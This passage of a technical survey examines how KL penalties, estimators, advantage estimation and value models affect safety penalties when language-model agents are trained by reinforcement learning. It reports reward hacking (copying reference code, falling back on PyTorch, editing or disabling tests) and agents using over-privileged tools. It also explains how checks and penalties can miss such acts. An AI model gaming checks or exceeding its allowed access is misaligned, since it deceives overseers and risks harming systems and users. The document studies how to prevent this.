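An agent can learn to fool a learned judge, so Li and Shi instead use ordinary programs that check the state before an action and the action itself. If an agent runs a destructive command, or places a call before completing a required check, the trainer penalises the tokens of that action. Compliant actions, such as making the required check, earn a credit, which the paper writes as β but which is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The trainer keeps the reward for completing the task and normalises it separately from the rule-based signal before combining the two. Training begins with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and the rule-based signal fades out once violations become rare.

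The agent receives a separate penalty for each forbidden action. In the calculations for the first view, this kept violations much rarer on long tasks than a single penalty per trajectory did.

The main test used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five random seeds on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands in a container. The penalty cut violations per episode by a factor of nearly six. This was not because the agent did less. It issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so violations per productive command fell by a factor of about eighteen. But the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts with the penalty and 12% without, a difference well within the noise. As Li and Shi acknowledge, the result is therefore little evidence about agents that are good at their work.

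The ablation used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Adding the penalty without the credits and the demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. With the full recipe, nearly all episodes were free of violations and task success stayed high.

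These were mostly easy cases for a safety penalty, because Li and Shi chose rules that do not determine whether the task succeeds, such as reading a record before changing it. The violation gain g is then close to zero, so even a small penalty c exceeds it. For a coding agent that can pass only by editing the tests, g is close to 1, and the ablation does not show how the recipe would handle that case.

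### Why a penalty alone teaches the agent to do nothing

When Li and Shi removed the task reward and trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero with every seed. They call this the inaction trap, where an agent can avoid forbidden actions by taking no action at all.

The same pressure can arise with the task reward in place if the agent always fails. Suppose four rollouts of a hard task all fail, and two include a forbidden command that subtracts 1 from the reward. The rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, with a mean of −0.5, so before any rescaling each token of the two rollouts without the command has an advantage of +0.5. If one of these was a careful attempt and the other stopped after a single line, training reinforces both equally. Stopping early is the more reliable way to avoid the penalty, so it may become the agent's usual behavior before the agent ever completes the task.

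A KL penalty could help here, which is a reason not to set β to exactly zero. With β = 0 and no successes, every policy that avoids violations has the same expected reward, including one that does nothing. With a small positive β, the best policy is close to the reference model with its violating trajectories removed. If the reference model normally works on its tasks, so does this policy. The credits for compliant actions in Li and Shi's recipe serve a similar purpose, since an agent has to act to earn them.

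### When the reference model has the bad habit

Yang and colleagues studied agents that use tools with more access than the task needs, a violation that a KL penalty may help preserve. For example, an agent asked about today's meetings could use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files. Both tools answer the question, so a reward based only on the answer doesn't distinguish between them.

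The benchmark has 544 such scenarios. Each offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any one of which can complete the task. The lower-privilege tools return temporary faults such as connection errors, and the agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Six of the eleven models tested used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

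Failed calls made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Longer tasks are likely to include more failed calls, so the rate of this violation may rise with task length.

Yang and colleagues also found that general safety training does not reliably carry over to the choice of tools. This counts against the view that staying close to a safe model is enough. If Qwen3-8B were the reference model, a strong KL penalty would hold the agent near a violation rate of 65%, and only an explicit safety signal would push it away from that rate. Their own method both trains the agent to prefer the less powerful tool and keeps a KL penalty to a frozen fine-tuned model, with a β fifty times that of MOSAIC.

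### Violations the reward does not detect

The main objection to the fourth view is that without a KL term, nothing restrains violations that the reward fails to detect. Baronio and colleagues found several such violations. Some models copied the PyTorch version they were supposed to replace. Others wrote a broken kernel and wrapped it in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. The team then added checks that gave zero reward to any answer containing certain PyTorch functions or the keywords for handling errors. These checks also penalize legitimate error handling, and the team could write them only after seeing the tricks. An agent with access to a production server may do damage the first time it commits a violation, before anyone can write a check for it.

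A KL penalty probably would not have prevented the copying, though. A copied implementation earned 1.3 points, 0.3 for correctness and 1 for matching PyTorch's speed. Suppose the starting model copies in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and otherwise fails. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the optimal policy copies about half the time at β = 0.19. Holding copying to 1% requires a β of 0.56, which is 560 times the value at which the team saw learning stall.

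The KL term matters more for undetected violations with a small gain. In the coding agent example, the reference model changes the test runner's settings in 1 of every 1,000 trajectories. If the gain is 0.2, the optimal policy makes the change in about 5% of trajectories at β = 0.05 and in practically all of them at β = 0.001. A developer who weakens the KL term gives up this protection, and neither more rules nor a larger c can replace it for acts that nobody has thought of.

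A judge that reads whole trajectories could catch some of these acts without a rule for each one. But training then rewards whatever the judge misses, which is why Li and Shi prefer rules. Their rules are harder to fool, but someone has to write each one by hand, and Li and Shi describe discovering such rules automatically as an open problem.

As a compromise, a developer could tune the KL term by domain, as DeepSeek does. The penalty could be small or zero on maths problems, where the checker covers nearly everything that matters, and larger on tasks where an agent can do harm that no checker detects. Alternatively, the developer could set β to zero but still measure the KL, so that people can read the trajectories where it is unusually high. This would not slow learning, and it could reveal violations that need a new rule. It would work best for detecting sudden departures from the reference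 model, and could miss acts that the reference model often commits, such as switching to a more powerful tool after an error.

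## Where the KL term enters the update

Whether a larger total KL counts for more against the safety penalty c depends on where the trainer puts the KL term, though the four views are written as if it always does. If the trainer subtracts the KL estimate from the trajectory's reward, the KL of all T tokens affects every token's update, and the sum can outgrow c. If the trainer adds the estimate to the loss, each token's update contains only that token's own KL, which is no larger in a trajectory of 50,000 tokens than in one of 500.

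### The coefficient on one token

The KL term changes the coefficient by which an update multiplies the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability. Write ℓₜ for the log-ratio of token t, which is log[π(aₜ | hₜ)/ρ(aₜ | hₜ)], and b for the baseline. With KL in a trajectory-level reward, the coefficient on token t is

R − c·1(violation) − b − β·(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T).

With KL in the loss, it is

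R − c·1(violation) − b − β·ℓₜ.

In the running example, the KL part of the first formula averages 0.05 at 500 tokens and 5 at 50,000, before subtracting the baseline. For a typical token, with a log-ratio of 0.063, the KL part of the second formula is about 0.003, roughly 1/300 of c, at any length.

GRPO divides both terms by trajectory length, which leaves this ratio unchanged, but dividing only the KL term, as the second view proposes, would change it.

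PPO often uses a version of the first formula in which the trainer subtracts each token's KL from the reward at that token. The coefficient on token t then includes KL from t onwards, and λ determines how much of that KL is included.

These formulas compare the terms one token at a time, but all tokens share the model's weights. If a change to one weight slightly shifts the predictions at 50,000 positions, the gradients of the KL terms at those positions add up and push the weight back. A KL term in the loss can therefore still limit small shifts spread over a long trajectory, but it does not penalize a decision for the divergence at other tokens.

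### What the baseline leaves

Subtracting a baseline removes the average KL charge, so only differences in KL between rollouts can compete with the safety penalty.

When two distributions are close, the average log-ratio is about half the log-ratio's variance, so a per-token KL of 0.002 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.004, or about 0.063. If the token log-ratios in the running example are independent, their sum over T tokens has a standard deviation of 0.063·√T, and multiplying by β converts this to reward units. The last column below gives the chance that a violating rollout ends up with a higher total than a clean one that earns the same task reward.

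| Tokens (T) | Average KL charge | Spread between rollouts | Chance that the violating rollout scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.71 | 16% |

The average total KL penalty grows a hundredfold between the first row and the last, but its spread grows only tenfold and is still smaller than c at 50,000 tokens. If the spread is unrelated to violations, it doesn't push the model towards or away from them, but it adds noise, so the trainer needs more rollouts to learn from the safety penalty. If the trainer standardises rewards within the group, the spread also affects the standard deviation they are divided by.

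Differences in per-token KL that persist through a rollout matter more. If some rollouts follow a plan that keeps them further from the reference model, the gap between their total KL penalties and those of other rollouts grows in proportion to T. If average per-token KL has a standard deviation of 20% across rollouts, the spread in total penalty is 0.01 at 500 tokens and 1 at 50,000. Differences in length have a similar effect. If violating rollouts tend to be shorter, as when the agent edits the tests to finish early, their smaller KL penalties counteract the safety penalty in every group, and sampling more rollouts doesn't remove this effect.

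With KL in the loss, none of these differences enters the advantage.

### K1 and K3

Trainers estimate the KL from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator affects the update as much as the placement of the KL term does. K1 is the log-ratio ℓ. K3, the estimator from *DeepSeekMath*, is e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ, which is never negative. Both estimators are correct on average, but that doesn't guarantee that their gradients are correct.

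Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that putting a KL estimate in the loss and differentiating it automatically gives only part of the KL's gradient. The KL is an average over samples from the trained model, so changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each sample and how often each sample occurs. Automatic differentiation of the estimate includes only the first effect.

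For K1, the missing part is the whole gradient. Differentiating ℓ gives every sampled token's log-probability gradient the same coefficient, and because probabilities must sum to 1, these gradients average to zero. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise without restraining the model, whatever the value of β. K3 in the loss does restrain the model, but its average gradient is that of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one.

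Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, also consider K2, which is ℓ²/2. They prove that K2 in the loss has the same gradient as K1 in the reward when the data come from the current model. But their proof treats a whole response as one action. If a trainer squares each token's log-ratio separately, the coefficient contains only ℓₜ, and the two placements again give different gradients.

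The next table applies these results to the earlier example of a command that deletes a production database. The reference model gives the command a probability of 0.0001, the trained model gives it nearly 1, and β is 0.05. For simplicity, the command is a single token.

| Estimator and placement | KL part of the coefficient | Charge on the command |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in a trajectory-level reward | −β·(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) | 0.46, on every token of the trajectory |
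| K1 in the loss | −β | 0.05, the same as on any other token |
| K2 in the loss, token by token | −β·ℓₜ | 0.46, on the command only |
| K3 in the loss | −β·(1 − e^(−ℓₜ)) | 0.05, on the command only |

For small departures from the reference model, K2 and K3 have almost the same effect when used in the loss. At a log-ratio of 0.063, K2's coefficient is 0.063·β and K3's is 0.061·β. Liu and colleagues therefore describe K3 as a first-order approximation of K2. The approximation fails for large departures because K3's coefficient can never exceed β, however rare the token is under the reference model.

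This cap weakens the protection against acts that the developer overlooked. For a single decision with reward r(a) for action a, Tang and Munos show that training with K3 in the loss settles at

π(a) = β·ρ(a)/(κ − r(a)),

where κ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the database command brings a net gain of 0.1, this formula gives it a probability of about 50%, compared with 0.07% for the policy that maximises J. With K1 in the reward, the gain must reach β·log(1/0.0001), or 0.46, before the command becomes as likely as not. With K3 in the loss, any rare act becomes common once its gain is well above β.

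K3 also makes it harder for the safety penalty to eliminate violations. Suppose the reference model violates in 1% of cases, with c = 1 and no gain from violating. At β = 0.05, K3 in the loss leaves a violation rate of 0.05%, whereas the policy that maximises J violates about 2 times in 100 billion. The reversed KL heavily penalises a model for almost never doing something the reference model sometimes does, including violating.

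### DeepSeek's correction

When the trained model gives a token much less probability than the reference model does, K3's coefficient has no upper limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies this as a source of noisy updates and unstable training.

The same problem can work directly against a safety penalty. Suppose the reference model commits a violation half the time and training has reduced this to 0.05%. When the agent next samples the violation, the safety penalty contributes about −1 to the coefficient, and K3 contributes 0.05 × 999, or about +50. DeepSeek does not discuss safety here, but this would happen when the reference model has a bad habit, such as using an unnecessarily powerful tool.

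DeepSeek multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the data. This ratio corrects for data from an older model and restores the missing part of the gradient. Differentiating the product gives the ratio times (K3 + 1 − e^(−ℓ)), which simplifies to the ratio times ℓ. In the example above, the KL contribution drops from +50 to about +0.35, so the safety penalty outweighs it. The KL penalty on the database command rises from 0.05 to 0.46.

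The corrected term is still in the loss, so it penalizes each token only for its own KL. If an agent first writes a plan to free up disk space by deleting the database, the reference model may then give the delete command a probability of one half, which makes the penalty on the command only 0.035. The term penalizes the plan's tokens for their own KL, but not for the KL of the command that follows.

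### The divergence that a token causes later

Tang and Munos split the gradient of the total KL into two sums. The first multiplies each token's gradient by that token's log-ratio. The second multiplies each token's gradient by the log-ratios of all later tokens, because an early token changes the contexts in which later tokens appear. A loss that differentiates per-token KL includes at most the first sum and omits the second. Tang and Munos find this omission in the pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source training libraries.

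A trainer can estimate both sums by multiplying the gradient of the whole response's log-probability by the response's total log-ratio. This estimate is noisy, and the paper describes two ways to reduce the noise: subtracting the average total log-ratio of the other responses in the batch, and, for each token, dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which that token cannot affect.

To test whether the difference matters, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with β = 0.001. Using K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL, probably because the model stayed close to its reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct per-token gradient did better, the full gradient did better still, and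 both ways of reducing noise improved the full gradient further. The only objective in this second test was to reduce the KL, so the results don't show how the full gradient would affect a safety penalty.

Leaving out later divergence can improve safety. In the earlier calculation, the reference model violates once in 1,000 turns, a violation brings no gain, and the developer subtracts c = 1 at most once per trajectory. The table gives the violation rates at which training would settle over 5,000 turns if each turn is a single decision and gradients are exact.

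| Placement | Violation rate at β = 0.25 | Violation rate at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 73% | 3 in 10 million |
| K3 in the loss, with DeepSeek's correction | 11% | 1 in 100 million |
| K3 in the loss, uncorrected | 82% | 24% |

With K1 in the reward, the coefficient on each turn includes the KL from avoiding violations on all later turns, and at β = 0.25 this KL outweighs the penalty c. With the corrected loss, only the current turn's KL counts against c. The violation rate still rises with the length of the run because longer runs have more turns.

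Uncorrected K3 does badly for a different reason. With it, the safety penalty can reduce the chance of a violation on each turn by a factor of at most (β + c)/β, which is 5 at β = 0.25 and 21 at β = 0.05. Even a small remaining chance per turn adds up over 5,000 turns. Moving the KL term from the reward to the loss therefore protects the safety penalty only if the estimator has the right gradient.

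Real training may stop long before it converges, and a model that almost never samples a violation gets little signal about violations from any of these terms. Supporters of the total KL can also object that the corrected loss lowers the violation rate by leaving out part of the objective, since the policy with 11% violations has a higher total KL than the one with 73% and scores lower on J.

### What happens in training runs

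In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared both estimators in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training set, with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each prompt, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens from the current model. The baseline for each response was the mean reward of the other four.

| Configuration | Gradient of the total KL | Result |
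|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss behaved as the theory predicts. When training stayed stable, the results were similar to those without any KL term. When it became unstable, the added noise was probably the cause.

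The sign of the estimator probably explains the collapse with K3 in the reward. Suppose training has halved a token's probability relative to the reference model. K1 is then −0.69, so subtracting it from the reward pushes the token's probability back up. K3 is +0.31, so subtracting it tends to push the probability further down. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to the high bias and variance of this configuration.

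They then compared the two stable configurations on other tests. In relative terms, at β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on two maths tests with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% on maths and 4% on the sciences. Higher values of β lowered performance in both configurations.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of using a correct gradient, because the same β restrains the model differently in the two configurations. The team measured output entropy and the KL from the reference model to the trained one, but neither measurement explained the gap.

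A further experiment put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for K1 and for K3. At β = 0.1, both versions beat K3 in the loss alone on every test. A developer who wants to average the KL over each trajectory's length needs K3, because averaging K1 favours long outputs. The averaged K3 has the correct gradient only if it is in both the reward and the loss.

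Many large training systems let data generation run ahead of the updates, so the model learns from rollouts that an older version produced. Shah and colleagues tested this kind of training with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle, using β = 0.005 and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Training was unstable without a KL term, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept it stable. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, which had the same token limit but used rollouts from the current model, the model trained without a KL term did best.

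None of these runs could show the KL outgrowing a safety penalty, because they had no safety penalty and the main runs were too short. At 1,024 tokens, the KL penalty in the running example has an average of 0.10 and a spread of 0.10, both a tenth of c. The recommendation to put K1 in the reward rests on maths and science scores for short answers, so an agent that writes 50,000 tokens may need a different choice.

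### Charging some tokens more than others

A developer can vary the KL term's strength from token to token instead of moving the whole term. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) reduce the penalty where the reference model is uncertain. They measure certainty on a scale from 0, when all tokens are equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability. They multiply each token's KL by this certainty raised to a chosen power.

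They tested the idea on addition with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model first learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to handle eight. Its success depended on a few critical tokens, where it had to process the extra digit and was unusually uncertain. With the ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its starting level. With the weighted penalty, that probability rose and stayed high, and the model learned the task much better.

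The KL penalty on the database command now depends on how certain the reference model is about what to do instead. If it is almost certain of another action, the penalty stays at 0.46. If its distribution has an entropy of 2 nats over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its certainty is 0.83. The penalty is then 0.38 if the certainty is raised to the power of 1, and 0.07 if it is raised to the power of 10.

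The method thus gives an agent the most freedom in unfamiliar situations. That helps it discover an eighth digit, whereas the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose would ask for help when its hypotheses disagree. The method also does little to stop the total penalty from growing with length, because ordinary tokens, where the reference model is confident, keep nearly their full penalty. Vassoyan and colleagues did not test safety, and they acknowledge that the weighting does not deal with a reference model that is confidently wrong.

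### Charging whole turns

A developer could also compute the KL for each turn and apply it to all the tokens in that turn. This makes no difference in a trajectory-level reward, because the total stays the same. In the loss, each token's coefficient then includes the KL of its whole turn but not of other turns.

The database command would then add 0.46 to the penalty on every token in its turn, including the reasoning that led to it. This improves on a per-token penalty if the agent plans and acts in the same turn, but the command still adds nothing to the penalty on a plan made in an earlier turn.

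The size of the average KL penalty relative to c would depend on the length of a turn, not the number of turns. At 500 tokens per turn, the average penalty in the running example is 0.05, whether the agent takes one turn or a hundred. But the kernel-writing agent of Baronio and colleagues could use about 22,000 tokens in one turn, which would raise the average penalty to 2.2, more than twice c.

### Charging the states an agent reaches

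All these versions compare the two models' actions in the contexts that the trained agent reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare states instead. They use the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair, with later steps discounted. They argue that a small change in actions can lead to very different states over a long task.

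One example is a simulated patient with diabetes. The reward partly reflects the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the original one. Its actions look similar at any moment, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The average KL between actions can stay small despite such a drift. The total KL reflects at least some of the drift because, by the chain rule, it is at least as large as the divergence between the states reached at any step.

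They trained policies on flawed rewards in several simulators and then measured the true reward. To penalise the states visited, they trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states from those of the original policy. The table gives the median over five runs with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher (less negative) scores are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

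| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL between states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² between states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Original policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

All the penalties prevented the disasters in the first row. But in the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalising the KL divergence between actions gave results about as good as no training, while penalising divergence in the states visited allowed real improvement. The χ² divergence grows with the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² reacts more strongly to states that the original policy almost never reaches.

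The theory also implies that the χ² penalty should be stronger when the flawed reward correlates less with the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same objective.

A penalty on states penalizes an unsafe act for as long as its effects last. Suppose the reference model deletes the database in 1 of every 10,000 trajectories, and the trained agent always does so halfway through a task of 50,000 tokens. The KL between actions adds 9.2 nats once. The KL between states, without discounting and scaled to the whole trajectory, adds 9.2 nats for each of the 25,000 tokens the agent generates while the database is gone. If the agent restores the database after 100 tokens, the penalty applies to only those 100 tokens.

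A penalty on states would help in the example of a disabled test, where the KL between actions falls to almost zero once the test is off. The reference model seldom reaches that state by itself, so the penalty would keep growing. But it would also keep growing after harmless choices with lasting effects, such as an unusual but sensible file layout.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold longer conversations, but they did not train such an agent. Anyone who did would first have to decide what counts as a state. If a state is the agent's full context, nearly every long trajectory reaches a new one, and a network trained to tell the agents apart could do so from trivial differences in wording. If a state is the contents of the files and databases, the penalty doesn't cover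 anything the agent does elsewhere, such as sending an email.

### Dropping whole trajectories

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) uses a KL divergence to select which trajectories to learn from. This KL compares the model that generated the data with the model in training, so it doesn't keep the agent close to the reference model. The generating model can differ from the model in training because the data come from older weights, or because the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software.

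Because errors from this mismatch accumulate with trajectory length, the method removes a trajectory from the update if the KL at any single token exceeds a threshold. For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues reduce the bound to 35, and to 8.2 if the total KL is 0.01 nats. All three bounds are too large to guarantee that an update improves the model.

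This method adds no penalty for unsafe acts, but when it removes a trajectory, it also removes that trajectory's safety penalty from the update. Because the threshold is the same at every length, longer trajectories are more likely to contain a token that exceeds it. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, the trainer drops 0.5% of trajectories with 500 tokens and 39% of those with 50,000. Li and colleagues recognise this bias against long trajectories and propose a variant that reduces it.

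*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a related filter that averages the log-ratio over the trajectory, so a single unusual token has less effect as the trajectory gets longer. But this filter removes only trajectories with a negative advantage, and a safety penalty usually makes a violating trajectory's advantage negative. A developer who uses either filter should check how many of the removed trajectories contain violations.

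## How far back a late safety penalty reaches

A checker may record a violation thousands of tokens after the decision that caused it. For example, a coding agent may copy a secret key into a script early in its work, and the key may go unnoticed until a scan of the finished commit. Training discourages the copying only if the penalty affects the tokens the agent generated when it copied the key. In GRPO it does, because all the tokens in a response share one advantage. PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which multiplies a later reward by a factor λ for every token between that reward and the token whose advantage it is computing.

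### Generalised advantage estimation step by step

Suppose the trainer subtracts the KL estimate from the reward at every token and the safety penalty c from the reward at the last one. GAE then works as follows:

1. Each token gets a reward rₜ. For most tokens this is only the KL charge, −β times the token's log-ratio ℓₜ. The last token's reward also includes the task reward R and, after a violation, −c.
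2. A value model, which the developer trains alongside the policy, predicts the total reward still to come from each context. Write V(hₜ) for this prediction. After the last token it is zero.
3. The residual δₜ = rₜ + V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ) measures how much better things went at token t than the value model had predicted.
4. The advantage of token t is δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …, up to the last token.

If the value model makes the same predictions with and without a violation, the penalty enters only the last residual. A token k steps earlier then receives −c·λᵏ.

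| Tokens before the end (k) | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 |
| 8,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁸ | about 10⁻³⁵ |

The usual setting is 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explains that this default comes from work on simulated robots and video games. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Only the agent's own tokens count towards k, so reading a long log file does not weaken the penalty further.

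The KL penalty on a token's own choice is part of δₜ, so it does not shrink with distance from the end. In the running example it averages 0.0001 reward units. With c = 1 and λ = 0.95, the safety penalty contributes less than that to the advantage of any token more than 180 steps from the end.

However, token-level GAE with λ = 0.95 also shrinks later KL penalties. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), or 20, so an early token carries roughly the next 20 tokens' worth of KL, which averages 0.002 however long the trajectory is. With λ = 1, the first token of a 50,000-token trajectory would carry an average of 5. Setting λ to 0.95 therefore stops the accumulated KL from outgrowing the safety penalty, but it also removes the safety penalty from all but the last hundred or so tokens.

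This concentration at the end may also make responses longer. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four maths problems that it always failed, so its reward was always −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell. They argue that longer responses lower the average loss per token, because at λ below 1 a negative final reward is spread more thinly over them. But the update follows the gradient of the loss, not its value, so their proof does not settle the cause. A simpler explanation is that the negative reward falls mostly on the last few tokens, including the one that ends the response, and so makes ending less likely. An agent penalised at the end for an early violation might likewise learn to keep working while still committing the violation.

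### What the value model has to predict

If the value model's prediction instead falls by c as soon as the agent commits the violation, the residual at that token contains the whole penalty, whatever λ is. An appendix to *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proves more generally that if the value model is exact, GAE gives the right advantage on average at any λ, because all later residuals average zero.

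The task reward also arrives at the end and decays by the same factor, so decay alone does not favour the violation gain g over the penalty c. Both affect an early token's update mainly through the value model, and their balance depends on which one the value model predicts better.

The value model may predict the task reward better than the safety penalty, because violations are rarer. If half of all attempts pass and 1% incur a penalty of 1, the variance of the task reward is 0.25 and that of the penalty is about 0.01. Ignoring violations altogether therefore increases the value model's squared error only slightly, so training does little to correct the omission.

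Wrong predictions can also reverse an update. In a constructed example from the same appendix, the first of four tokens decides whether the final reward is 0.55 or 0.45. The value model predicts 0.35 after the better choice and 0.65 after the worse one. With λ = 0.8, the better choice gets an advantage of −0.048, so training makes it less likely.

Value models make many errors of this kind. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one that they had trained with PPO on maths problems. They cut responses at nine points and had the policy complete each truncated response 128 times to estimate the true chance of success at that point. They then checked whether the value model correctly predicted a rise or a fall from one point to the next. It did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, a false claim lowered the chance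 of success by 0.99, but the value model predicted a small rise.

Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO, has the value model produce one number per token and adds these numbers up to get the log-odds of success. By Bayes' rule, the correct number for a token is

log[probability of the token in attempts that succeed / probability of the token in attempts that fail].

The average score on maths tests rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The predictions improved only slightly. When the policy was fixed and the loss was the same, the new value model predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary one.

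A copied key might be easier to detect than a mistake in algebra, so these figures may understate how well a value model could predict a safety penalty. The method assumes a final reward of 0 or 1, so a developer who subtracts c could train a second value model of the same kind to predict the chance that the checker will record a violation.

### Decoupled-GAE

The trainer often uses the same λ to compute the value model's training targets, so the penalty also fades from the targets for early tokens. An early token's target then consists almost entirely of the value model's predictions for the tokens just after it. If the value model fitted each target exactly and treated each context separately, the penalty's effect would spread back about 20 tokens per round of training and take about 400 rounds to cover 8,000 tokens. A neural network that generalises across contexts may learn faster.

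In Decoupled-GAE, Yuan and colleagues train the value model with λ = 1, so its target at every token is the total reward that followed, and update the policy with a lower λ. They argue that using separate values adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever the value model predicts, but the four-token example above shows that this is true only if the policy's λ is 1.

They also train the value model on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning starts. In their runs, the common practice of initialising it from a reward model made the advantages of early tokens too high and caused response length to collapse. They tested the full method, VC-PPO, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a reward of 1 for correct maths answers and −1 for incorrect ones, β = 0, and a context of about 8,000 tokens. The scores below are the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt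 on the AIME, an American maths competition.

| Method | λ in the policy update | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | none | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

A policy can thus learn well from long responses even when λ removes the final reward from most tokens, which suggests that the value model supplied much of the signal. It is less clear how much Decoupled-GAE contributed. The reported score drops from 41.9 to 29.4 without it, but that run matches the λ = 1 run on three of four measures. The drop may therefore come from using λ = 1 in the policy update rather than from how the value model was trained.

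### What it costs to remove the decay

With λ = 1, the value predictions between token t and the end cancel, and the advantage becomes the total reward from token t onwards minus V(hₜ). The safety penalty reaches every earlier token in full, and so does each KL penalty. The advantage also varies more, because it depends on everything that happens after token t. In the table above, raising λ from 0.99 to 1 lowers the score by 12.5 points.

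Fatemi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the value model's error at λ = 1 that grows in proportion to the length of the response. This bound is loose for long responses because the intermediate predictions cancel, so the error cannot exceed the range of the value model's predictions at any length.

A trajectory-level advantage needs no value model, but it spreads the penalty over harmless tokens. This problem gets worse with length, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods. The update is still right on average, because the same harmless actions also occur in clean rollouts, where they get a positive advantage. But it gets noisier as rollouts get longer, because each extra token adds a similar amount of variance to the gradient while the violating token's contribution stays the same. Learning equally well from the penalty therefore takes roughly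 100 times as many rollouts at 50,000 tokens as at 500.

### Assigning credit by turn

A trainer can instead apply λ once per turn. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat the agent's whole response in a turn as one action, with one value prediction and one advantage. They tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
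|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

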